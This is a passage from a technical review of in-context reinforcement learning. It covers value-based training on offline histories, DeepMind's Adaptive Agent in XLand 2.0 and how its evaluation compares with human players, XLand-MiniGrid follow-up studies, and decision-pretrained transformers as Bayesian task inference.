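A larger change is to stop asking what the source algorithm did. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, kept the transformer and the recorded histories but trained the network to estimate Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and plays well afterwards. For each recorded step, the simplest version moves the estimate towards the target

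$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x_{t+1}, a')$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the context after the step, including the new observation. At test time the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a record shows an agent wandering around a dark room until it reaches the goal by accident. A network that imitates this record learns to wander too. With value targets, the last step gets credit for the reward, the step before it gets credit for leading there, and so on backwards. The network can then piece together a direct route that no agent in the data took.

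The maximum also covers actions missing from the data, whose values the network may overestimate. Tarasov et al. therefore compared plain Q-learning (DQN) with two methods designed for fixed datasets. CQL lowers the values of actions missing from the data, and IQL avoids relying on those actions when it computes its targets. The score was the average over 100 test episodes as a fraction of an expert's. Across the grid-room datasets, CQL beat algorithm distillation by 28.8 per cent on held-out goals, IQL by 23.7 and DQN by 16.6. On XLand-MiniGrid, a more varied collection of grid tasks, algorithm distillation scored 0.22 and IQL 0.46, with only 1 per cent of the usual data.

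The size of the advantage depended on how good the play in the data was. When trained on only the first third of each learning history, algorithm distillation never scored above 0.4, and DQN did best. With the last third, where the source algorithm was already competent, imitation was competitive if the data covered enough goals. Nearly all the value-trained models were ahead when the episodes were shuffled, which destroys the record of improvement.

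In *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on even weaker data. Their bandit had 10 arms and 200 pulls, and each arm's average payout depended on five hidden numbers shared by all arms. They mixed random pulls with histories from LinUCB, a relative of UCB that exploits this shared structure, and measured the total expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm.

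| Share of LinUCB histories in training | Loss with Q-targets | Loss with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0 | 220.9 |
| 25% | 33.9 | 173.8 |
| 50% | 36.2 | 140.0 |
| 75% | 36.4 | 78.3 |
| 100% | 38.1 | 46.3 |

The large gap in the top row is expected, because a perfect imitator of random play plays at random. In the bottom row, the data consists entirely of a competent learner's histories, so the imitator is effectively doing algorithm distillation. The gap there is small, and it nearly vanished with two other transformer designs (38.1 against 39.9, and 36.5 against 40.0).

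Q-targets need data that includes the good actions, even if they were taken by accident. Lin and colleagues left three of the ten arms out of each task's training record. In 21 per cent of test tasks, the model chose one of the omitted arms when one in the record was better. Adding CQL's penalty did not reliably improve the results, although CQL had worked best in Tarasov's room environments.

### A better learner or a better guess

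Some of this work explicitly builds on task inference. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) still uses imitation but gives more weight to actions that led to more reward. It describes its transformer as extracting information about the task and then acting on it. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues made the inference a separate component. An encoder, trained to predict rewards and next states, condenses recent steps into a vector, and the Q-learning transformer receives only these vectors. Liu's group argues that raw records mix up the task with the habits of whoever collected the data. Noise distillation is an extreme case because the demonstrator's moves point to the goal during training, but the model's own moves at test time do not. Liu's group reports consistent gains over earlier methods, including Tarasov's, on unseen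 tasks from the training distribution.

In the other value-based experiments the role of inference is less obvious, but the mathematics gives a hint. A perfectly trained Q-network satisfies

$$Q^*(x,a) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(x',a') \,\middle|\, x, a, M\right]$$

where $x'$ is the context after action $a$. Like the perfect imitator, it weighs every task $M$ by its probability given the context. The imitator then does what the source algorithm would have done in those tasks, and the Q-network does what would earn the most. So value targets can raise the score without improving either the learning procedure or the guess about the task, simply because the agent makes better use of the same guess. This would explain why imitation does worst on early, clumsy histories and nearly catches up when the data comes from competent play.

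Telling both kinds of model the true task would test this explanation, because any gap that remained could not be due to inference. Lin's group did tell their model the goal in a small one-step problem where it was otherwise hidden, but they had no imitator for comparison. The model picked the best action 88 per cent of the time with two observations from the current task and 95 per cent with 26, which matched its rate when told the goal. An equally long history from unrelated tasks was no better than none. The model clearly used its context to find the goal, but the problem had only one unknown number, so any sensible learning algorithm would look the same.

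Training a network with Q-learning also does not imply that it performs Q-learning in context, and Lin's group does not claim that its network does. The training program computes the targets, and the network need not repeat that computation once its weights are fixed. Learning curves also show little about which algorithm the network runs. In Tarasov's grid rooms, an ideal agent needs at most four episodes, and the measured scores were stable over 100 episodes, so any learning ended early.

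Tarasov's group ran one test outside the training family. They trained agents on 19 by 19 dark rooms with two sets of controls, for example normal and reversed, but never mixed the two within one history. They then tested the agents in a room where each half used a different set. An agent that can only identify a single set of controls for the whole room will keep making mistakes as it crosses the middle, whereas a general learner could discover that the controls depend on its position. Every method did worse than in uniform rooms, even with 200 episodes to adapt. The value-trained agents still outperformed algorithm distillation, but Tarasov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not solve the problem. On this evidence, value targets made agents more capable but left them with much the same difficulty adapting outside the training family.

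## How DeepMind trained the Adaptive Agent in XLand 2.0

If agents struggle with tasks outside their training family, one response is to make that family enormous, as DeepMind did with the Adaptive Agent. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) returned to the reward-driven method of RL² and applied it to a large transformer and billions of simulated 3D tasks. Their paper calls a single attempt a "trial" and a series of attempts an "episode", but this report continues to use "episode" for a single attempt.

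### Worlds, goals and production rules

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first XLand, a simulator that generates 3D worlds and games to play in them. A program assembles the terrain from tiles and adds players and movable objects, such as purple cubes and yellow spheres. Each player sees the world in first person and can pick up and carry objects.

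A goal is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false at any moment, such as "the player is holding a black cube". The player earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The Adaptive Agent receives both the goal and the reward as inputs, whereas Stooke's agents, which were meant to play well on the first attempt, received the goal but not the reward.

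XLand 2.0 has simpler goals. Each involves one relation between two things (touching, being within a metre, holding or seeing) or its negation. The difficulty comes mostly from a new element, the production rule, which consists of a condition and a list of objects. When the condition holds, the objects in it disappear and the listed objects appear. One of the paper's examples is

$$\text{near(yellow sphere, black cube)} \rightarrow \text{purple cube, black cube}$$

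If the player brings the sphere within a metre of the cube, both vanish, and a purple cube and a new black cube appear. In effect, the sphere has turned into a purple cube.

A task can hide its rules from the player in three ways. It can hide a whole rule, revealing only that the rule exists. It can replace an object with a numbered placeholder throughout the rules. Or it can hide the relation and show only the objects.

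One of the group's hand-made test tasks, "Wrong Pair Disappears", shows why the player has to experiment. The goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. In the easier version of the task, the player receives these two rules:

$$\text{touching}(?_1, ?_2) \rightarrow \text{black cube}$$
$$\text{touching}(?_3, ?_2) \rightarrow \text{nothing}$$

Suppose $?_1$ is a yellow sphere, $?_2$ a purple pyramid and $?_3$ a black sphere, and the world contains nothing else. Bringing the yellow sphere and the pyramid together makes the cube. Bringing the black sphere and the pyramid together destroys both, and without the pyramid the task can't be solved until the next episode. If the two spheres touch, nothing happens. The player cannot tell from the image or the rules which pair makes the cube.

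A player with no memory of earlier episodes succeeds at most half of the time. It picks the right pair first in a third of cases. In another third, it starts with the two spheres, which wastes time but destroys nothing, and then has an even chance of picking the right pair next. A player that remembers earlier episodes can succeed in every episode after the first. For example, if the pyramid and the black sphere destroyed each other, the yellow sphere must belong to the right pair. The player can then try the yellow sphere with each of the other two objects, since the wrong combination does no harm.

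Bauer and colleagues also built four "Same Signature" tasks, which look identical at the start, down to the number of hidden rules, but no single fixed plan can solve them all. In one, the player has to bring together two objects of the same colour. Another requires using three rules in sequence, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. In the last, the player has to destroy a black sphere before making the goal object, or the sphere will destroy it.

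A generator created the training tasks. For each task, it picked a random goal and built a chain of rules, one to four steps long, that led to the objects in the goal. It added up to ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which used up objects and produced only distractors, and then hid a random part of the rules. Because of the dead ends, an agent that triggered every rule it could would often make its task unsolvable.

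### Why the training rewards exploration

For each series, the training program draws a task and a number of episodes, from one to six. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds of simulated time, or 75 to 300 steps. When it ends, the world returns to its initial state, except that the agent may face a different direction. As in RL², the agent's memory carries over to the next episode and resets only when the task changes. At every step, the agent also receives the time and number of episodes left. It earns no reward for intermediate progress, such as triggering a useful rule.

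An agent that remembers the right pair can make the black cube sooner in every later episode and hold it for more steps, so finding the pair early increases its total reward across the series.

The agent has less incentive to give up reward now for information it can use later. The discount factor is 0.99 per step and applies across episodes, so a reward 75 steps away counts for 47 per cent of its value and a reward 300 steps away for 5 per cent. An experiment at the start of a long episode therefore gets almost no credit for the reward it makes possible in the next one. This matters little in most XLand tasks. There is no reward to give up until the black cube exists, so trying pairs is also the best way to earn reward in the current episode.

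Bauer and colleagues checked whether the agent explores more when it has more episodes left. Its first-episode score was almost the same in a series of eight episodes as in a series of one. An agent that gave up early reward to gather information should score lower at the start of the longer series. They suggest the agent's behaviour may be optimal for these tasks, or that discounting may have made it short-sighted.

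In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested the components of this kind of training separately. They fine-tuned a language model to estimate the value of each move in a small grid world with holes to avoid, where each map was repeated for several episodes. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an agent that always wins.

| Training condition | Score |
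|---|---|
| Each map lasts 30 episodes on average, context of 1,024 tokens | 0.67 |
| The same, but rewards after the current episode do not count | 0.41 |
| The same as the first row, but with a context of 64 tokens | 0.00 |
| The same as the first row, but with a new map every episode | −0.05 |

Exploration required both repetition and memory. Assigning credit across episodes helped in the grid world, but removing it made no appreciable difference in a three-armed bandit. The bandit result is consistent with the Adaptive Agent, which learned to explore even though future rewards were heavily discounted.

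### Memory with and without attention

At each step, the agent's network combines the image, the goal, the visible rules, the last action and reward, and the timing into one vector. A Transformer-XL, a transformer designed for long inputs, then processes these vectors. Each of its six layers can look up stored values from the last 300 steps, which is the maximum length of one episode. Those values already carry information from earlier steps, so in principle information can pass up through the layers from 1,800 steps back, or six episodes of maximum length.

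The group compared this memory with two recurrent networks of the same total size, 76 million weights, after 50 billion training steps. The plain recurrent network failed to adapt. The other could look up 64 of its own earlier states, one from every eighth step, and recovered most of the transformer's performance, though the transformer was still best. The ability to look up earlier moments apparently mattered most. Recurrent networks had been good enough for the bandits and small mazes in RL², where there was much less to remember.

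Each of these component tests used a single training run per design. This is less of a concern because the median score varied little across five training runs of a 76-million-weight agent (a standard deviation of at most 0.04).

*METTA* (2026) recounts that earlier work found transformers unstable in reinforcement learning because the training signal keeps shifting as the agent explores. Bauer's group used two known remedies, normalising the values before each layer and adding gates that control how much of a layer's output passes through.

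### Choosing tasks the agent can learn from

Most randomly drawn XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn anything from, so DeepMind tried two ways of selecting better ones.

No-op filtering decides whether a new task enters training by running the current agent on it ten times and comparing the agent with a policy that does nothing. The task is accepted only if the do-nothing policy does not score too well, the agent does not already succeed too often, and the agent's scores vary between runs. The agent must also do clearly better or clearly worse than the do-nothing policy. Accepting worse scores lets in tasks where the goal is already met and the agent undoes it by acting.

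The other method adapts *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which revisits training levels according to how much the agent still seems able to learn from them. The Adaptive Agent's version keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks, each scored this way. With a probability of 0.2, it trains the agent on a task from the archive. Otherwise it only tests the agent on a new task, which replaces the lowest-scoring task in the archive if it scores higher. The original method also trained on new levels. Training only on archived tasks follows the "robust" variant from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021).

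A task's score measures how badly the agent misjudges its future reward:

$$\left| r_t + \gamma \hat v_{t+1} - \hat v_t \right|$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\hat v_t$ is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward still to come. If the agent expects 10, receives 1 and then expects 9.1, the error is close to zero. If the objects it needs vanish and its estimate drops from 10 to 0, the error is 10. The program averages these errors over only the last episode of a series, because large errors are normal while the agent explores in early episodes. If they persist to the end, the agent has probably not worked out the task.

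Both methods did far better than uniform sampling, on first attempts as well as later ones. Level replay did best, especially when the agent had many episodes. Under both methods, training began with simple tasks and moved on to ones with more rules, although neither measures complexity. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) used the same kind of error to choose among tasks generated by a learned world model.

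### Muesli, the algorithm that changes the weights

The slow learning, which adjusts the weights, uses an algorithm called Muesli. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, designed it to combine two ideas: improving the policy in limited steps and learning a model of what will happen next. In the Adaptive Agent, a small network on top of the transformer predicts rewards, future values and the agent's own actions up to four steps ahead. Muesli uses one-step predictions to estimate the advantage $A(a)$ of each action, which is how much more reward it should bring than the policy's average. It then trains the policy towards

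$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{\text{clip}(A(a),\,-1,\,1)}$$

Suppose the policy gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, and their advantages are 1 and −1. The targets are then 0.88 and 0.12. Advantages of 100 and −100 would give the same targets because they are clipped to 1 and −1, which limits how far one wildly wrong estimate can shift the policy. Muesli adds a conventional policy-gradient update, which also makes rewarding actions more likely.

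Hessel's group used Muesli to match MuZero, a strong DeepMind system, on 57 Atari games without MuZero's search through many possible futures. A Muesli agent uses its model only during training and acts by sampling from its policy. The Adaptive Agent has no separate planner, so any planning it does while solving a new task must happen inside the transformer. All the ablations use Muesli, so they don't show how much it contributes compared with another algorithm.

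### Starting from a smaller teacher

The largest transformers also needed help from a teacher, a smaller agent that had already trained from scratch. For the first 4 billion steps, the researchers added a loss that pulled the student's action probabilities towards the teacher's. The student collected experience by choosing its own actions, and the teacher computed its own action probabilities from the same history.

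Bauer and colleagues tested this in a two-player version of the environment after 22 billion training steps. Without a teacher, a transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million. With a 23-million-weight teacher, the larger model clearly outperformed the smaller one.

Learning from a teacher helped even after accounting for the teacher's extra experience. In another test, teacher and student both used transformers with 23 million weights, and the researchers counted the teacher's 25 billion steps as part of the student's budget. The student still did much better than an agent that had trained for longer without a teacher. The researchers suspect that networks form poor internal representations early in training that are hard to undo later, whereas a student starts with better guidance. A third generation improved further, but by less.

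### Reward instead of learning histories

Bauer's paper calls this step distillation, but it is quite different from algorithm distillation, in which Laskin's transformer imitated learning histories. The Adaptive Agent doesn't train on learning histories. Its teacher is an already trained agent with fixed weights, which supplies actions for only 4 billion of the single-player version's 100 billion steps.

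The teacher adapts in context, so the student briefly imitates an in-context learner. But the teacher learned to adapt by maximising reward, and neither agent imitated a hand-designed learning algorithm.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this type of training as guiding a network to discover its own reinforcement-learning algorithm. One advantage is that the network does not copy a source algorithm's slow progress. If one failed experiment reveals the right pair of objects, the policy that earns the most reward uses that information immediately.

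However, as with RL², it is hard to tell from a high reward which procedure the network learned. All XLand tasks use the same few colours, shapes and relations, so an agent could do very well through task inference alone. "Wrong Pair Disappears" is almost entirely task inference, since the player only has to identify three objects.

### The scale

DeepMind trained two versions of the final agent. The two-player version trained on an equal mix of single-player tasks and cooperative tasks in which both players have the same goal. Its partners came from a pool that started with a random player and gained a copy of the agent every 500 million steps.

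| | Single-player version | Two-player version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the transformer | 169 million | 265 million |
| Weights in total | 353 million | 533 million |
| Training steps | 100 billion | 70 billion |
| Teacher's training steps | 25 billion | 22 billion |

Training the single-player version took five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including a week to train the teacher. The agent was still improving when training stopped. At 7.5 steps per second of simulated time, 100 billion steps amount to about 420 years of play.

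XLand 2.0 can generate at least $10^{40}$ different tasks, but DeepMind drew a fixed pool of 25 billion before training. Even if every series had been a single episode of the minimum length, the agent could have trained on only about 5 per cent of them, so it cannot have memorised the pool task by task. The pool is less varied than its size suggests, because it combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, where a game is a goal with its production rules. The agent could therefore meet the same game in many different worlds.

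## What the Adaptive Agent did on unfamiliar tasks

Bauer and colleagues at DeepMind froze the trained agent's weights and tested it on two sets of single-player tasks. The first set contained 1,000 tasks from the training generator, in terrain the agent had not trained on. They discarded any task whose goal and rules also appeared together in the training pool. The second set contained 30 "probe tasks" they wrote by hand, including "Wrong Pair Disappears" and the four "Same Signature" tasks.

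### How the scoring works

Rewards in XLand are hard to compare across tasks. A player earns one point per step while the goal is met, so holding a cube that is already there earns far more than holding one that takes half a minute to make. To put tasks on a common scale, the researchers trained a copy of the agent further on the test tasks, updating its weights. They then divided the frozen agent's reward by the copy's best reward in a final episode, which they used as an estimate of the maximum. A score of 1 means that the frozen agent did as well as the copy, but both may have done poorly, because the copy also failed at some of the hardest tasks.

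Only the last episode of a series counts towards the score, so an agent with five episodes can use the first four to experiment and still score 1. The group tested the agent on series of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 episodes, although it had never trained on more than six. They averaged 50 runs for each task and series length.

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" summarises the agent's scores across a set of tasks with the median and the 20th percentile. If the 20th percentile is 0.5, the agent scored at least 0.5 on 80 per cent of the tasks. In an average, high scores on easy tasks would hide failures on hard ones.

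### From experiment to routine

The agent's score rose with more episodes on over 80 per cent of the generated tasks. The second episode brought the largest gain, and later ones added less. On its first attempt at a task, the agent did as well as one trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

Wrong Pair Disappears illustrates the improvement. The version in this test hid both rules completely, and its terrain had one-way drops and blocked views. With only one or two episodes, the agent tried various combinations of objects, and either made the black cube or destroyed something it needed. Once it had found the right pair, it returned to that pair by more efficient routes in later episodes. With eight episodes, its final score was close to that of the fine-tuned copy. Bauer and colleagues call the early phase "hypothesis-driven exploration"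 and report the same progression in many other probe tasks.

### The comparison with people

The evidence for the "human-timescale" adaptation in the paper's title comes from a study with 100 human players. Each player first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the mechanics of XLand, then attempted the 30 probe tasks. The researchers could reset the agent's memory between series but not a person's, so each player attempted each task in a single series of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 episodes. Each player did the tasks in a different order, with similar tasks kept apart. Technical problems ruined 3.4 per cent of the 3,000 series, which left about 19 players for each combination of task and series length.

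People and the agent both improved with more episodes, and on most tasks the agent's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few episodes. Absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their results. Bauer's group therefore also plotted human scores as a fraction of the best human score, and the agent's scores as a fraction of the agent's best. This corrects for lag but also removes any real difference in skill, so these curves compare only how quickly the two improved.

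The comparison also leaves out prior experience. The people had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of handling objects, while the agent had the equivalent of about 420 years of play in XLand. "Human-timescale" describes only the time each needed on a new task after that experience.

The group used scores on the probe tasks to choose the training settings for its best agent. The agent never trained on these tasks, but choosing settings this way probably makes it look somewhat better on them than it would on a fresh set.

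Only the agent could solve some tasks, and only people could solve others. One version of "Small Workstation", which the agent could solve and people could not, requires combining eight objects on top of a high plateau, where a clumsy touch sends them over the edge. The player can read all the rules in advance, so the difficulty is probably in the controls. In "Spacer Tool", which people could solve and the agent could not, two objects have to end up close together, but lifting either one or touching it with the avatar's body destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Bauer and colleagues explain that situations like this are extremely rare in XLand.

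### Two players

A separate agent, trained partly on cooperative tasks, improved on nearly 90 per cent of 1,000 generated two-player tasks when it played with a copy of itself. In "Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly", one of 28 hand-written tasks for two players, an opaque wall separates the players and two of the three starting objects can't be moved. The players have to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order. The two copies did this more reliably with more episodes, and they divided up the work in similar tasks.

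To check whether the partner was contributing, the researchers picked 216 generated tasks that one player could solve alone. They compared two copies of the agent playing together with one copy whose partner acted at random. The two copies scored much higher, both on first attempts and later. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the copies were sharing the work. That is plausible, but a random partner can also get in the way or trigger a rule that destroys an important object, so part of the gap may come from interference. A partner that stood still would have been a better comparison.

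Because both players ran the same network, the results also don't show how well the agent would adapt to a stranger with different habits.

### Bigger models, longer memories and more tasks

Bauer and colleagues trained transformers with 6 million to 265 million weights, each for 75 billion steps with the same small teacher. Larger models scored higher, especially in longer series and at the 20th percentile, so size helped most with adaptation and with hard tasks. On logarithmic axes the scores lie roughly on a straight line, which the group read as a sign of a power law. However, the largest transformer was only 44 times the size of the smallest, which is a narrow basis for predictions about much larger ones.

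Larger models also need more computation per step. With a fixed budget of $2 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, the smallest model could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. At that budget, performance peaked at about 57 million weights. When the researchers counted only the computation used to update weights, and not the computation used to run the agent in its environments, larger models still performed better, but by a smaller margin. They suspect their hardware ran the larger agents inefficiently.

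The benefit of a larger transformer also depended on varied training. In one experiment, every task took place in the same empty room, with 5,000 different starting positions for the objects. Performance fell once the transformer had more than 42 million weights. With 4,000 different terrains, performance was still rising at 75 million weights, the largest size in that comparison. The two sets of agents learned from different teachers, so the terrain may not explain the whole difference.

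Training on a larger pool of tasks also raised scores for both model sizes tested. The group compared a pool of 200 million tasks, built from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with the full pool of 25 billion. The larger model gained more from the full pool, perhaps because it had overfitted more to the small one. Laskin's Key-to-Door models had similarly depended on the number of training tasks, at a far smaller scale.

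The results for memory are more surprising, because extra memory helped even when the agent could already reach back to the start of a task. The researchers varied the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps. A series of five episodes lasts at most 1,500 steps, yet scores on these series kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200. The researchers suggest that the agent can more easily use steps it can look up directly than older information that reaches it only through the layers.

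### Where improvement stopped

Agents trained on series of up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. To see whether this was a fixed limit, the group trained new agents on series of up to 24 episodes. Some of these also had a longer memory. A small recurrent network summarised recent events at each step, and the transformer stored only a sample of the summaries. This let it use information from up to 7,200 steps earlier without extra computation. With both changes, agents kept adapting for more than 30 minutes of simulated play.

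The longer series made the biggest difference, and they helped even without extra memory. Extra memory did not help without longer series, because the agent had never trained on a situation where the memory was useful.

A textbook learning algorithm keeps improving for as long as there is something to learn, so one would not expect it to depend on the length of its training series as these agents did. Ma's distilled bandit models had similar trouble with interruptions longer than those in training. Still, agents trained on series of six episodes could handle about 13 at test without help, so they had not simply learned a routine for a fixed number of attempts.

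### Learning from a demonstration

The researchers also tested whether the agent could learn from another agent's play. The fine-tuned copy controlled the avatar during the first episode while the frozen agent received the images, actions and rewards as usual. The frozen agent then took over. During training, the actions in its memory had always been its own.

On the median probe task, the agent did better with a demonstration than without one at every series length, but it scored lower in the second episode than the demonstration it had just received. The results varied a great deal between tasks. The Spacer Tool demonstration came from a human expert because the fine-tuned copy could not solve that task.

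| Probe task | What it requires | Effect of a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Up High | A short route to an object on a plateau | Near-perfect play |
| Find the Cube | A long, winding route | No improvement |
| Match Colours | Triggering one hidden rule | Perfect score |
| Three Steps | Triggering three hidden rules in order | The agent recalls only some of the rules |
| Irreversible Production | Three rules, with the last objects close together | Near-perfect play |
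| Spacer Tool | Pushing two objects with a third | No improvement |

The length of the demonstrations seems to explain much of this. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the demonstration in Find the Cube was too long for the agent's memory. In crowded scenes, the agent also knocked objects out of place and ended up in situations the demonstration had not covered.

In one task, the path forks and the goal is a yellow cube to the right, which is visible at the start but not from the fork. In videos on Bauer and colleagues' project website, the agent went left for several episodes in a row and earned nothing. After one human demonstration, it reliably went right. In a mirror-image task with a black cube on the left, the agent did well without help, so training may have given it a preference for black cubes or for the left.

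### Which reading fits

The simplest explanations can't account for the agent's behaviour on tasks with hidden rules. No memorised plan can solve all four Same Signature tasks. Marks's rule of returning to where the reward was would not be enough either, because to make the black cube again, the agent has to remember which objects it combined, find them and repeat the combination.

The experiments with longer memory add to this. Once an agent has found a solution, it needs to remember only its latest success, so a memory of many episodes is most useful before that point, for keeping track of combinations that have already failed. Bauer and colleagues argue that the gains in later episodes show the agent draws on evidence from many episodes, not just the previous one. That seems right, although the fork in the path is an exception. An agent that learned from failure in general would have tried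 the other path after one or two fruitless episodes, and so would an agent following the simple rule of win-stay, lose-shift.

The agent's structured experiments are good evidence against a narrow rule, but they do little to show whether it relies on task inference or runs what the paper's abstract calls "a general in-context learning algorithm". Task inference could be enough for the generated test tasks, because they use the same parts as the training tasks. It would also produce structured experiments, because an agent that knew the task family perfectly would try the combinations most likely to reveal which rules were in force.

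The probe tasks are a better test because people designed them, and some require behaviour that is rarely needed in the generated tasks. The clearest failure of this kind is on Spacer Tool, though it is less decisive because the fine-tuned copy, which learned through weight updates, failed too. The agent may have had trouble finding the trick or controlling the objects precisely. Even so, it learned nothing useful from a successful human demonstration. Bauer's group suggests that Spacer Tool, and a similar task in which objects have to change form before the player can carry them, are too far from the training tasks. This is what we would expect if adaptation worked mainly within the training family.

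The Adaptive Agent may also explore because it loses little reward by doing so in XLand. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) examined bandits in which the first arm gives an above-average reward but not the best one. Agents trained to maximize total reward, as the Adaptive Agent was, learned to stay with the first arm, however long they trained. Early in training they could not yet use what they discovered, so exploring only lowered their reward, and they learned to avoid it. The Adaptive Agent might have explored much less if XLand had included many such tasks.

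Hoppmann and Scholz, who survey the research that led to the Adaptive Agent, argue that it is hard to tell how far such abilities are genuine meta-learning without precise definitions and measures. One practical measure would be to leave a whole type of goal or rule out of training and then test the agent on it.

### What others found with similar rules

XLand is not public, so other researchers have had to build their own versions. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moved the system of goals and production rules into a two-dimensional grid. The simulation is simple enough for a single graphics chip to run millions of steps per second. It comes with four collections of at least a million tasks each, ranging from a "trivial" one with no rules to one with up to 18 rules per task. In the main experiments, the agent did not receive the goal or the rules, so it had to discover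 both.

Nikulin and colleagues trained a recurrent network with the RL² method and tested it on 4,096 tasks with 25 episodes each. Its performance was far from optimal, particularly at the 20th percentile. This was still true on the hardest collection after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as the Adaptive Agent had.

The researchers then left some types of goal out of training but kept all the types of rule. On the omitted goals, the agent did much worse in all four collections, including the one without rules. It mostly could not find out by trial and error that it now had to put two objects side by side, although knowing how to stand next to an object or pick it up should have been enough. This suggests that the agent had learned to choose among familiar goals.

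The same may not be true of DeepMind's agent. The network in this experiment was a plain recurrent one, a type that had also failed to adapt in XLand, and it had no teacher or method of selecting useful tasks. It also had to work out the goal from rewards alone, whereas the Adaptive Agent received the goal as an input. But the experiment withheld something that DeepMind's generated test set did not.

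Most of the same researchers also tried algorithm distillation on this kind of task. For *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used 50,000 GPU hours to record the learning histories of ordinary agents on 28,876 tasks, plus a simpler set of 10,000 tasks without rules. They trained transformers with 25 million weights to imitate these histories, then gave them 500 episodes on each of 1,024 new tasks. On the simpler set, the average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. The algorithm that produced the histories had finished at 0.92 on its own tasks.

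With the larger dataset, the transformers improved faster but reached a similar level. Their performance dropped as tasks involved more rules, even on tasks from the training data. This result is hard to interpret as a failure to generalise, because the models had not yet learned to solve their training tasks. Most had made only one pass through the data, and raising the number of training tasks from 100 to 3,000 improved the results.

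The same study tested a decision-pretrained transformer, which learns to predict the best action from a shuffled sample of experience. It showed no in-context learning, even on the simplest tasks. Experiments in Dark Key-to-Door pointed to a likely cause. When each observation included a flag for whether the agent had already found the key, the model learned to collect both rewards. Without the flag, it found the key but not the door, apparently because it could not infer from shuffled experience that it should look for the door next.

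Some of these difficulties have nothing to do with adaptation. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained Transformer-XL agents on 60 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, one task per agent, with ordinary weight updates. Performance collapsed on the hardest tasks, where the agent has to line up two objects before it can make the goal object. Learning to describe their own position, goal and progress helped the agents considerably on easier tasks but did not prevent this collapse. Nasir and colleagues point out that agents get no reward for the intermediate step, and that earlier work solved such tasks by training on easier ones first. DeepMind's selection of tasks may therefore explain much of the gap between its results and the others.

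*Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained several recurrent agents together in a different open environment, each with its own weights, on tasks assembled from five types of subtask. The agents then solved combinations twice as deep as any in training. This result is encouraging, but the subtasks were still of familiar types, so the test was easier than the one with missing goal types.

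## Decision-pretrained transformers and the test for Bayesian task inference

The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which learned nothing in context on XLand-MiniGrid, has done much better in bandits and small rooms. Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced the method in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and proved that a perfectly trained model would do exact Bayesian task inference. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues used only a model's choices to test whether it was doing this inference.

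### Training on the right answer

To make a training example, a program draws a task at random and collects a record of interactions with it. The record can come from random play, an expert or a learning algorithm. The program then picks a state and labels it with the best action. The transformer learns to predict the label from the record and the state. A bandit has only one state, so the label is the best arm.

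The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the transformer, $s$ is the chosen state, $a^*$ is the best action there, and $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions in the record. The sum makes the model practise on short records as well as long ones.

Lee's labels are always correct, unlike the actions that algorithm distillation imitates. The training program created the task, so it can supply the correct label even when the record holds too little information to infer it.

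At test time, if the model is given an existing record from a new task, it takes the action with the highest predicted probability. If it has to gather its own experience, it starts with an empty context. It then samples actions from its predicted probabilities and adds the results to the context, although nothing in its training rewards exploration.

### Why a perfect model would do Thompson sampling

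The model still explores because it cannot predict the labels with certainty. Suppose there are only two bandits, which are equally common. In one, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2. In the other, these probabilities are reversed.

Take 2,000 training examples whose record is a single pull of arm 1. Arm 1 is the better arm in 1,000 of them, and about 800 of those pulls succeed. In the other 1,000, about 200 succeed. So 1,000 records show a success, and 800 of these have the label "arm 1". The records are identical, so the model has to give them all the same prediction. If it gives arm 1 a probability of $q$, its average loss is

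$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.8$, where it equals 0.50. Greater confidence raises it to 0.64 (at $q = 0.95$), and ignoring the evidence raises it to 0.69 (at $q = 0.5$).

The same reasoning applies to any record $D$. The best prediction gives each action the probability that it is the right one, given the evidence:

$$\pi^*(a \mid D) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is best in } M]$$

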